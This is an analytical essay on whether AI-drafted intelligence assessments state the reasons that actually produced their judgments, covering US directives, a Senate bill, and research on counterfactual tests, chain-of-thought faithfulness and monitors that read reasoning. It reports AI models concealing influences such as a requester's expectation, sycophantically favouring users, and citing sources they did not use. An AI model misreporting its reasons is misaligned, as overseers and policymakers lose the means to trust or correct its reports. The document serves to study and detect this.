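| 4, alternatives | The draft explains why another outcome is less likely | Whether the model could have chosen that outcome |
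| 7, consistency | The draft compares the judgment with the last one | Whether the model copied the last one |

Adding evaluators would not solve this problem. If five of them gave the draft the same scores, their agreement would show only that they had read the text the same way.

An evaluator who can see the underlying reports has a better chance of noticing a false justification. If the file contains a central banker's remark that the currency will soon fall and the assessment never mentions it, an expert will want to know why. But even a passing mention would give the expert much less reason to be suspicious.

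The ombuds depends on someone raising a concern. A human analyst whose manager pushed for the word "likely" knows what happened and can report it. If a model picks up the manager's preference from an email thread, it won't report it, and the officer who approved the draft may not know there is anything to report.

### Inferring bias from the text

Reviewers sometimes conclude that something other than the evidence shaped an assessment, as they did with the 19 products that the CIA retracted or revised in February 2026. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which identified them, could hardly have reconstructed how the analysts reached each judgment, so it presumably relied mostly on the reports' contents.

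That kind of inference can be reasonable, since a report that leaves out all the contrary evidence deserves suspicion. But the author might have wanted a particular policy, had sources on only one side, or been careless, and the text could look the same in each case. Readers' own politics also influence their judgment. The president appoints the board's members, so a critic could ask whether policy preferences influenced which reports the board retracted.

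For AI analysts, the larger problem is that this method finds writing that looks slanted, and a model that has followed a requester's expectation can still use neutral language and discuss the evidence on both sides. Evaluators would do better to compare many assessments. If a service's AI analyst predicted devaluations far more often in one region than in others with similar reserve figures, the pattern might be visible across 50 products even though each one looked fine. There could be a good reason for the difference, but evaluators would know to look for it.

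### When a model checks the draft

The CIA plans to have AI tools check drafts against the tradecraft standards. A model can check every draft within minutes and may well apply the standards more consistently than tired reviewers do. It would also be good at finding omissions, such as a missing confidence level.

A checking model can make a draft more misleading by prompting the AI analyst to fill in a missing assumption. Suppose the checker reports that the devaluation draft states no linchpin assumption. The AI analyst adds that the judgment assumes the finance minister will stay in office, and the draft passes, although neither model has tested whether the judgment depends on the minister. A careful reader could have noticed the gap in the original draft, but the revised draft fills it with a false answer.

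A human editor who asks for a linchpin assumption can cause the same mistake, but an automated checker could cause it in every assessment, and the revised drafts would score higher.

An agency could give the checker more than the draft, such as the AI analyst's chain of thought. The checker might then notice that the analyst returned to the central banker's remark six times but barely mentioned it in the assessment. Comparing the two would catch some reasons that were dropped during drafting, but the agency would have to add this step because the tradecraft standards don't cover the chain of thought.

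### What the directive on AI requires

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Directive 505, sets policy for AI across the US intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on January 17, 2025. A technical amendment was later made to reflect executive orders that President Trump issued on January 20.

Under the directive, people remain responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge, reject or replace what an AI system recommends. The officer who approves the devaluation draft therefore has a strong reason to examine it, but no new way to find out what produced the judgment.

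Human review can make a justification true in one sense. If the officer studies the reserve figures and would have concluded "probably" without the draft, the assessment correctly gives the officer's reasons, whatever the model's were. This is the best argument for relying on human accountability, but it holds only if the officer forms a separate judgment, which is difficult after reading a persuasive draft. In the experiments with swapped photographs, people sincerely defended choices they had not made, and an officer might do the same for a model's conclusion.

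The directive also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies can omit this notice to protect operations, sources and methods, or security. The notice might lead a policymaker to read more carefully, but it would not show whether the assessment's stated reasoning is faithful.

Even disclosing the use of AI may be difficult. McMahon points out that Standard 1 already requires analysts to describe their "methodologies," which could include using AI. But analysts may not know that a tool used AI to sort or process material before it reached them.

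Agencies must periodically audit their AI systems for performance and compliance with guidance. They also need a process for handling unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased outputs. If the AI analyst predicts a devaluation and it happens, probably no one will consider the assessment inaccurate. An auditor could reasonably count a false statement about the main source as an inaccurate output, but would first have to discover that it was false.

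Another clause requires agencies to keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs, as far as practicable. A record of the inputs would list both the reserve figures and the remark, so it wouldn't show which one affected the output. It would still be very useful, because reviewers need to know which reports the model had before they can rerun the task with one removed.

The directive comes closest to requiring true reasons in a clause on the analytic standards. Where relevant, agencies must design and use AI so that their personnel can follow Directive 203 and a separate directive on sourcing. Standard 1 concerns the sources behind a judgment, so one could argue that an AI analyst that misreports those sources prevents its users from meeting the standard.

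ODNI does not spell out that interpretation. The only specific step it attaches to the clause concerns access to data and AI outputs. On analytic bias, Directive 505 refers readers to Directive 203, which doesn't mention AI. Directive 505 does not expressly require a model's stated reasons to be the ones that produced its judgment.

AI that is free to the public is exempt from almost all of these rules if the agency uses it lawfully, on the same terms as everyone else and without modifying it. An analyst who used a free chatbot in this way to help assess published reserve figures would not trigger the directive's notice or audit requirements.

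### What the Senate's bill would add

The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S.4615), which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported to the Senate on May 20, 2026, would put analytic standards into law and create new rules for AI. Several of its sections could affect AI-written assessments.

| Section | What it would do | Would it apply to the devaluation assessment? |
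| --- | --- | --- |
| 603 | Write the analytic standards into law and require agencies to measure how well they follow them | Yes, if the assessment uses several types of intelligence |
| 703 | Order a study of whether to mark AI-generated intelligence, and new policy on AI agents | Possibly, depending on the study and on how the system works |
| 705 | Require regular reports to Congress on planned new uses of AI | Possibly, if the agency had not used AI this way before |
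| 706 | Require labels on AI outputs that help develop intelligence for lethal targeting | No |
| 707 | Fund research on how AI could contribute to accidental escalation | No, though the research would cover judgments that fail to weigh alternatives |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes section 603 as codifying Directive 203, but the provision would go further than the directive by requiring most products to include a dedicated section explaining their sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and consistency with earlier analysis. Products under 300 words and anything produced for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt from this requirement.

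Agencies would also have to develop metrics for how well they follow the standards. They would use these to evaluate individual performance, plan training and inform Congress.

A dedicated section would give testers specific assumptions to test. If it named the finance minister's survival as a linchpin assumption, the agency could change that assumption and see whether the judgment changed. Without such tests, the requirement could make matters worse. A language model can easily write a page of tradecraft explanation, and an officer evaluated on the metrics would have a strong incentive to let it. Congress might then receive figures showing better compliance when the agencies had only produced more unchecked explanations.

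Section 603 requires a product to describe the sources behind its judgments. An assessment that named the wrong main source would therefore break the law as well as the directive, but the section provides no way to detect the violation.

#### Marking and logging

Section 703 would order the intelligence agencies' chief AI officers to examine whether to identify information that AI generated or materially modified, and how to preserve that identification over time. Directive 505 already requires notice to recipients, but the notice can easily disappear when an analyst copies a paragraph into another report. A label that stayed with the paragraph would help an agency find every assessment that relied on a faulty model, though it would not help a reader tell whether a justification was true.

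The same section would require the Director of National Intelligence to write policy guidance on AI agents that choose and carry out actions themselves and, in doing so, to consider procedures for logging an agent's actions and the associated inputs. If an AI analyst searched the files itself, such a log might show that the AI opened the report containing the central banker's remark just before it wrote "probably." An evaluator would then know which report to investigate first, though the log would not prove that the remark changed the judgment.

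The bill's definition of an AI agent excludes systems that only generate information or advice for a human to act on. An AI analyst that searched databases itself would probably count as an agent. If an officer gave the same model a file and asked for a draft, it probably would not, even though its justification could be just as false.

Section 706, the most detailed disclosure rule, would require labels stating that AI was used, which model it was, what task it performed, and whom to contact with questions about the model's data and performance. The label would have to be visible to anyone who later handled the material on an intelligence system. But the rule would cover only intelligence that could reasonably be useful for lethal targeting, so it might apply to a report on a missile site but not to a forecast of a currency devaluation.

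#### Status of the bill

None of this was law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US SB4615* (2026) shows no action on the bill after the committee filed its report on August 5. The House intelligence committee has approved its own version, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

The Senate typically adds its intelligence bill to the annual defense bill through an amendment, so the bill does not need to pass by itself. The Senate had not yet done this in July, when Senator Welch's office described the process in *FY27 NDAA Dear Colleague* (2026). The defense bill is now part of other disputes. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it at the same time as defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that 12 senators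 wanted to remove provisions on military technology and intelligence sharing with Israel. If the analytic standards do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, their supporters will have to introduce them again.

### Proposals for stronger rules

McMahon proposes adding a paragraph on generative AI to Directive 203's objectivity standard. Analysts who used generative AI would have to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This requirement would catch an officer who had approved the devaluation draft without understanding it, but not one who understood and believed the argument from the reserves, even if the model had based its judgment on the remark.

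McMahon's requirement that AI tools revise their findings in light of new information would do more to reveal a false justification. In his example, a tool reads a surveillance report on an espionage suspect who drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, and suggests that the suspect may have been trying to avoid surveillance. A second report then establishes that someone else was driving, so the tool should revise its finding.

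An agency could apply the same idea to the devaluation by giving the AI analyst a report that the published reserve figures were wrong. If the model still wrote "probably" and still cited the reserves to support its judgment, the agency would have good reason to doubt the justification. McMahon presents this as a way to keep a tool's assumptions consistent and up to date. To use it as a check on stated reasons, an agency would have to supply such reports deliberately, because corrections won't arrive on their own for every assessment.

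McMahon also recommends a standing group to study how AI affects the analytic standards, and a "pre-mortem" to anticipate failures. In the pre-mortem, one committee would write scenarios in which analysts used AI to assess a crisis, and another would look for ways the AI could contribute to an intelligence failure. Neither the standing group nor the pre-mortem committees would review individual assessments, but a good committee might identify false justifications as a risk and recommend testing for them.

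The clearest requirement is in a 2021 report on explainable AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. McMahon urges the intelligence agencies to adopt the report's principles. One is that a system's explanations should correctly reflect the process that generated its output, which is essentially a requirement to be faithful. Two others are that a system should give reasons or evidence and that users should be able to understand its explanations. An AI analyst could satisfy those two with a clear argument from the reserves while violating the requirement to be faithful.

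At present, a developer could meet every explicit requirement in Directive 505 without measuring whether its model's explanations are faithful. Adopting the NIST principle would settle what agencies expect of an AI analyst, but an agency would still need evidence that a model complied, and it can't get that evidence by reading the model's explanations.

Other proposals would require assessments to show which parts came from AI and describe the prompts that produced them. Publishing the prompt could reveal one of the most worrying influences, the requester's own expectations. If a treasury official asked whether devaluation was likely, "as we expect," another reader could see the phrase and discount the answer. But the prompt would not reveal a preference the model found in an email thread while searching the files, unless the agency also disclosed what the model retrieved.

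Comparing several different models could also help. If three models read the same file and only one predicted a devaluation, an analyst would know to look more closely. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because models from different developers may have learned the same assumptions about a country from similar text, and all of them could attribute their forecasts to the reserves instead.

Agencies could also keep audit logs and review AI-based judgments that turned out to be wrong. Such reviews might well uncover false justifications, because people ask harder questions after a failure. But the reviews would miss false justifications for correct judgments. If the government did devalue, nobody would have reason to reopen the assessment, and the service might go on treating the reserve figures as the basis for the correct forecast.

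## How can an agency test whether a justification is true?

An agency can test whether the AI analyst relied on the sources its draft names by changing those sources and seeing whether the judgment changes. This counterfactual test needs no access to the model's weights, and it can reveal an influence that the model conceals. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 agree or disagree with political statements while posing as a radical Republican. The role raised its rate of agreement by 32 percentage points, and on average 48 percent of its explanations mentioned the role. When they told it to hide the role, the mentions stopped, but its rate of agreement still rose by 39 points.

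For an assessment, the test has five steps.

1. Choose what to measure, such as whether the draft judges an event likely.
2. List the factors that the draft names as reasons, including its main sources and any linchpin assumption. Then list factors that should have no influence, such as the requester's opinion or the order of the reports.
3. Make a copy of the file for each factor, and remove or change only that factor.
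4. Run the AI analyst many times on the original file and on each copy.
5. Compare how often the judgment appears, and check the differences against the reasons in the draft.

The agency should decide before the fourth step which results would count against the justification, because people can explain away almost any result afterward.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI analyst has to judge whether one state will attack its neighbor. In its draft, it writes that an attack is likely and that its most important source is an intercepted order to move ammunition to the border. The file also contains a truck driver's account of delivering the ammunition, and the requester wrote in the tasking that they expect an attack. The agency runs the task 100 times on each of four versions of the file. The numbers in this example are invented.

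| Version of the file | Runs that judge an attack likely | Difference from the full file, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything included | 75 of 100 | |
| Without the requester's line | 55 of 100 | 0.20 ± 0.13 |
| Without the intercepted order | 73 of 100 | 0.02 ± 0.12 |
| Without the order and the driver's account | 40 of 100 | 0.35 ± 0.13 |

The intervals allow for chance variation between runs. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that judge an attack likely with two versions of the file, and n is the number of runs of each version, the approximate interval is

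(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the requester's line, the square root is √(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 0.066. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.13.

The interval for the effect of the requester's line runs from 0.07 to 0.33. It is entirely above zero, so the line very probably made the AI analyst more likely to predict an attack, which the directive forbids. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the line was not the only influence, since the analyst judged an attack likely in 55 runs without it.

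Removing the intercepted order made almost no difference, but this does not show that the draft named the wrong main source. The interval runs from −0.10 to 0.14, so a moderate effect is still possible. More importantly, the driver's account contains the same information, so the AI analyst could still learn about the ammunition. When the agency removed both reports, 35 fewer runs judged an attack likely. The judgment therefore depends heavily on the ammunition, as the draft implies.

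To find out whether the order mattered more than the driver's account, the agency needs a fifth version that leaves out only that account. If about 73 runs still produced the judgment that an attack was likely, either report would be enough, and the draft should have named both. If only about 42 did, the driver's account would have been the main source, and the draft would have named the wrong one.

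It would also help to remove two unimportant reports of similar length, in case a shorter file changes the judgment by itself.

### When sources repeat each other

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading it can be to remove a single source. The researchers used long documents such as financial reports, which often give the same figure in a chart, a paragraph and a summary. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, answered questions about facts that appeared more than once in the pages they received. The researchers then covered either the passage that the benchmark lists as the source or every copy of the fact they had found.

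The models still correctly answered 76 to 94 percent of the questions they had originally got right when only the listed passage was covered, but only 20 to 53 percent when every copy was covered. For 41 to 56 percent of the original correct answers, depending on the model, a tester who covered only one passage would have wrongly concluded that the answer did not depend on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed no more than about 10 percent of answers. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), but the effect was large for all four models.

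Yuan and colleagues point out that even covering every copy can't show which copy the model read. This matters for Standard 1, because two reports of the same event can differ greatly in reliability. They also tried ContextCite, which estimates how much each passage contributed by removing many random combinations of passages. When a fact had copies, the method divided the score among them, and the listed passage received about a third of the score it would otherwise have had. Ranking sources this way could place a decisive but well-corroborated fact below a minor one that only one report mentions.

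An agency can group the source reports by what they say and remove one group at a time. This is more practical than testing every combination, because ten reports can be removed in 1,023 different combinations. At 100 runs each, testing them all would take more than 100,000 drafts.

Forming the groups is hard to automate. When Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies, it found about 55 percent of the pages that contained one, and about a third of the pages it flagged contained none. An officer who knows the file would probably do better, especially with reports that describe the same event in different words.

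### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Another way to deal with repeated information is to change it everywhere. In the attack example, the agency could edit both reports so that the ammunition goes to the southern border instead of the northern one. If the next draft still mentioned the northern border, the AI analyst would have got that detail from somewhere else.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used this method to test whether models take their answers from the documents they cite or from their training. They looked for a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the old value instead of giving the new one, it had relied on its training rather than the passages.

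Across six open-weight models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the classifiable answers came from training. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of those answers still carried a citation. This test can therefore detect when a model answers from training but cites a document it did not need, which Khan and Bhuyan's planting experiment could miss.

At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so an article headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. Models could read the correct year in the title, and the test wrongly counted answers taken from there as relying on training. Fixing the mistake roughly halved the measured rates. An agency that removed an intercepted order could make the same mistake if a later cable summarized the order.

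Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also relied more often on what it had learned in training when the edit was less believable. It repeated the old date in 4.6 percent of cases when the new date was two to five years away, and in 16.3 percent when the new date was more than a century away.

Changing a value works best for details such as dates and places. No report contains the judgment "likely," so the agency would have to test it by changing what a report implies, for example by having the ammunition move away from the border.

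### Tests on the chain of thought

An agency that has the AI analyst's chain of thought can also edit it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and ran them mostly on a large Anthropic model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer. If the answer stayed the same, the missing sentences had not affected it.
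- **Inserted mistakes.** They put an error into one step and let the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrase.** They reworded part of the reasoning, in case the model had hidden useful information in its choice of words.
- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with dots, in case the model only needed more computation and not the reasoning itself.

In one question, 30 percent of people owned a television, and 24 percent of those owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it calculated 6 percent and chose a wrong option, so its answer depended on the written steps.

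The results varied greatly by task. Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, and dots did not improve it, though later experiments have found that meaningless text can help newer models. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the large model's answer less often than a much smaller model's. The models are very old now, but researchers still use the tests.

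If an AI analyst passes these tests, its chain of thought affected its judgment, but the tests don't show why it wrote that chain of thought. An AI analyst that built a one-sided case because of the requester's line would also pass. Failing is not conclusive either, because a model may have several ways to reach the same answer. Lanham and colleagues presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof that the reasoning was faithful.

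The test can also change which model looks better. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Google's gemma-3-4b-it did relatively well when the researchers deleted its reasoning and relatively badly when they made it unlearn individual steps. Meta's Llama-3-8B showed the opposite pattern, partly because many of its reasoning chains were empty or garbled and did not count in the deletion test. An agency that compared two models with only one of these tests might choose the wrong model.

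### Can a second reader detect a false justification?

Running hundreds of drafts takes time, which an agency could save if an expert or another model could read one draft and tell whether its reasoning was faithful. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FaithCoT-Bench*, using more than 1,000 chains of thought that four models had written for questions on logic, algebra, biology and general facts. Two experts read each chain and judged about a third unfaithful. The researchers then compared the experts' labels with those from eleven automatic methods.

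They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of unfaithful chains it found. A perfect score is 100. The table gives averages over the four question sets.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Random guessing | Inserting a mistake | Cutting the reasoning short | Another model reads the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 57 | 51 | 74 |
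| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 47 | 40 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 35 | 27 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 40 | 46 | 47 |

Reading the reasoning worked best on average, though it was far from reliable. Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are harder to check because their false explanations are more convincing. That may be true, but random guessing also scored lower on the stronger models, probably because they produced fewer unfaithful chains of reasoning. Reading beat guessing by about 31 points for both Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini, and by 24 for Gemini.

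A bigger problem is that the experts based their labels on signs in the text, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. Their labels may therefore partly measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned about people's ratings in general. A model that reads the same text can agree with the experts even when both are wrong about what caused the answer, and any test that correctly disagreed with the labels would lose points on the benchmark. The scores are better evidence about spotting poor explanations than about detecting hidden influences.

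A reader who also has the source documents can check more, but not always enough. Abbas and colleagues asked three people to judge whether 120 answers had come from the passages or from the model's training. Their judgments matched the experiment's labels in 77 to 82 percent of cases. They could tell the difference because the researchers had edited the passages to give different dates from those in the training data. In an ordinary file, the two would usually agree, so a reader could not identify the source of an answer this way.

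The researchers also tried programs that check whether a passage supports a claim, but these did no better than chance at identifying answers that came from training. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits normal use better than it fits their experiment. They had removed the old date from every passage, so a good checker should have detected that the cited passage contradicted the answer.

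### What access to the model's internals adds

Barez and colleagues distinguish failures by what a tester needs to find them. A careful reader can find some in the text alone, such as when a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16 centimeters and then uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the correction. To find a hidden influence from the prompt, a tester has to change the prompt and run the model again. But if a model reaches its answer by a shortcut it learned in training, and its written reasoning is consistent, Barez and colleagues think only access to its internals will reveal the shortcut.

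Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervened directly on the internals of five small open-weight models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into parts that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Each model answered a question twice, once immediately and once after writing a chain of thought. The researchers identified the concepts that were active both times, removed them from the computation, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell:

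Δp = P(answer | normal computation) − P(answer | shared concepts removed)

Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the drop, so finding the same concepts in both runs would not have been enough to show that they affected the result. Some of the concepts that affected the probability did not appear in the written reasoning.

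Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful, which would be misleading for an assessment. Suppose the requester's line activates a concept such as "expected attack" in both runs. Removing the concept would make "likely" less probable, so the AI analyst would score as more faithful even if its reasoning never mentioned the line.

This test and truncation also use different criteria for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues included only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, but Lanham and colleagues would take that stability as a sign that the reasoning came after the fact. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues found larger models in the same family generally more faithful, while Lanham and colleagues found them less so. An agency that buys a model because of its "faithfulness score" should ask which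 test produced the score.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that combines the two approaches by corrupting individual reasoning steps and tracking how the model's internal state changes. Attribution graphs can go further and trace particular steps of a computation, but they give useful results for only a minority of prompts.

Access to a model's next-word probabilities can help, even without fuller access to the model. Abbas and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to each possible next word with and without the source documents. This distinguished answers based on training from answers based on the documents better than deleting passages did, with an average AUC of 0.79 against about 0.61. But companies often withhold these probabilities for their strongest models. The method also mostly detected whether the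 model could answer from training, rather than whether it had done so. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original date without any documents in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it followed the edited passage. At best, fewer than half of the method's warnings were correct.

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use all these methods. One that buys access to a closed model may be limited to changing the file and rerunning the model. That is enough to answer the main question, which is whether the requester's line or the intercepted order changed the judgment.

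### Limits of testing

The number of drafts the agency needs depends on how many factors it tests and how small an effect it wants to detect. Testing ten factors with 100 runs each, plus 100 runs of the original file, would require 1,100 drafts. To narrow the interval for the intercepted order from ±0.12 to ±0.05, the agency would need about 600 runs of each version. Asking the model only for its judgment would take less computation, but the model might judge differently when it does not have to write an assessment.

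Arcuschin and colleagues' study of loan, hiring and admission decisions used almost four million requests to models and cost about $5,000, or $97 for each unmentioned influence it found. Stopping tests early when a result was already clear, or had little chance of becoming significant, saved about a third. Applications are short, however, and testing an AI analyst that searches a large file for every draft would cost much more per run.

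Testing many factors also produces false alarms. If an agency checks 20 factors that have no effect, on average one will fall outside its 95 percent interval by chance. To limit false alarms, Arcuschin and colleagues required stronger evidence the more factors they tested, which made small effects easier to miss. An agency can also miss effects if it records only whether a draft says "likely", since a source might move the judgment from "likely" to "very likely" or change only the confidence level.

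An agency can test only the factors that someone has listed. In the worked example, 40 runs judged an attack likely even without the order and the driver's account. Those judgments might come from other reports, or from something the model learned in training, such as a belief that this government usually carries out its threats. Removing such a belief from the model's weights is harder than deleting a report.

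Edits can also make a file unrealistic. If the agency removes the intercepted order but another report refers to it, the AI analyst may notice the gap and become more cautious for that reason alone. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model check their edited applications, and it rejected 42 percent of the proposed factors because the edits changed something else. Some odd combinations still passed the check, including an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

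Stronger models may be better at noticing such edits. In about a quarter of cases in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited date but also stated the correct one and objected to the source. The smaller Qwen models did this only once in total. A model that recognizes an altered file might behave differently than it would on a real request.

Finally, these tests measure effects across many runs, but the policymaker receives only one document. In the worked example, 75 drafts judged an attack likely with the requester's line and 55 did so without it. Leaving chance variation aside, the line could have changed the judgment in as few as 20 of the 75 drafts or as many as 45, and the agency can't tell which ones. The agency can infer more about a single draft when the effect is larger. If only 5 runs had judged an attack likely without the two ammunition reports, at least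 70 of the 75 drafts would have depended on those reports, and the agency could be fairly confident that any given one did.

A limited search found no published counterfactual test of AI-written assessments that follow Directive 203. The *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) uses the directive's nine standards as a framework for evaluating AI systems, but rating a system against the standards does not establish whether its stated reasons produced its judgments. A counterfactual test would not need secret material. The fictional field reports that Yousuf and colleagues gave to models would be a good starting point, because the plots hidden in them show which reports should matter.

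## Can AI analysts be made to state their real reasons?

An agency that finds a false justification can change how the AI analyst works, what it reads, how its developer trains it, or what the finished assessment claims about itself. Changes to the procedure, the input and the training all aim to reduce hidden influence, the share of drafts in which a factor changed the judgment but the text does not give it as a reason:

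hidden influence = share of drafts the factor changed × (1 − disclosure rate)

Suppose a requester's stated opinion changes the judgment in 20 of every 100 drafts, and the AI analyst discloses this in 5 of those 20. The other 15 drafts don't mention the influence. The agency can lower that number by reducing how often the opinion changes the judgment or by getting the AI analyst to disclose the influence more often.

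### Reasoning before concluding

The simplest change is to have the AI analyst work out its judgment in a chain of thought before drafting the assessment. But the model may still settle on an answer before it starts reasoning, and asking for more reasoning may not help.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) measured how well a second model could tell from a chain of thought whether a cue had changed the answer. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made little difference.

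They also tried four instructions on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, including one that asked for an exhaustive account of its reasoning and one that defined faithfulness. An instruction that described the test itself was fairly effective, which suggests that the model could partly tell when a cue had determined its answer. Training the model still beat the best instruction by 25 points on a 100-point scale. An agency could easily add such an instruction, but should not rely on it.

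### Answering sub-questions separately

Another procedure splits the question so that the model does most of the work without access to the biasing information. One copy of the model might summarize what has happened to the reserves while another summarizes what the finance minister has promised, and neither would see the requester's message. A final step then combines their answers.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this on an Anthropic model of the Claude 1.3 generation, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts with its accuracy on prompts that had a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by the user.

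| Method | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Change with a biased prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −11.3 points |
| Sub-questions answered together | 85.6% | −16.0 points |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | −3.6 points |

Splitting the question helped only when the model answered the sub-questions separately. It was most easily biased when it answered them together. Answering separately also made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning. Inserting mistakes into that reasoning changed the final answer 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.6 percent for an ordinary chain of thought.

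The model is very old, and the method lowered accuracy by about four points. Bias can also still enter at two steps. The model that chooses the sub-questions sees the original request, so it could ask about falling reserves and never about the minister's promise. The model that combines the answers also sees the request, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it can ignore answers that don't fit its bias. Intelligence questions may also be harder to split, because how far to trust a minister's promise depends partly on the reserves.

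### Computing the judgment from a table

An agency could have the AI analyst only score each item of evidence against each hypothesis, as in Heuer's method, and have an ordinary program compute the final judgment from the scores by a fixed rule. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on the same principle, in which a model translates a question into symbols and a conventional program solves it.

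Calculating the conclusion from the scores makes the final step necessarily faithful, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic and see which scores determined the result. It also prevents an analyst from filling in a matrix and then reaching a conclusion that contradicts it, as nine British analysts did.

But the rule doesn't explain the scores, and a model that had already settled on devaluation could choose scores that lead to that conclusion. The agency could ask it to explain a score, but the explanation would be another written justification that might be false.

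Scoring each report in a separate context could also help. A fresh copy of the model that saw neither the other scores nor the request could not adjust its score to reach a preferred total. The copies might still all make the same assumption about the country.

A fixed rule is also crude. If three cables repeat the central banker's remark, the rule counts it three times unless someone groups the cables first. Someone also has to decide which totals mean "likely" and which mean "roughly even chance." No published experiment appears to have tested whether such tables make AI-written assessments more faithful, so the argument for them is based on their design.

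### Withholding the requester's expectations

The directive forbids a requester's expectations from shaping a judgment. An agency might tell the AI analyst to ignore those expectations, but Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that instructions of this kind work badly.

In one experiment, two models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in 65 scenarios. The researchers varied the applicant's race and gender and compared each answer with the same model's answer when the prompt omitted both. They measured how far apart the two answers were in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50 percent chance of "yes" and 2.2 means a 90 percent chance.

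| Instruction | Distance from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from the blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but every instruction moved individual answers further from the answers the model would have given without the information. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 initially favored men, but it favored women when the researchers asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

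A second experiment used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. Each prompt gave both sides' accounts, and the researchers varied only which side was the user's. Both models strongly favored the user's side. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to favor the user, it became biased against the user.

Removing the information worked much better. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer of a copy that did not know which side was the user's, and the model usually adopted it. GPT-4.1 did so 83 percent of the time when the copy favored the user and 76 percent when it did not. The researchers take this difference as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but it could also mean that the bias affected how the model weighed the copy's answer. Either way, both answers are on record, so a reviewer can see when the model overruled its copy. An agency could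 avoid the problem by using the copy's judgment directly.

Someone still has to remove the information properly. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own redacted prompts, 18 to 33 percent of them kept gendered pronouns, depending on the instruction. An officer could instead rewrite "Is devaluation now likely, as we expect?" as "How likely is devaluation before the end of the year?" But the files or the question might still reveal what the requester thinks.

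This remedy reduces hidden influence without making the model more open about what affects it. It can also make the assessment less useful. Standard 5 requires assessments to be relevant to the customer, and a treasury official considering an emergency loan needs to know how the loan would affect the exchange rate. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that knowing certain facts can sometimes make a decision fairer.

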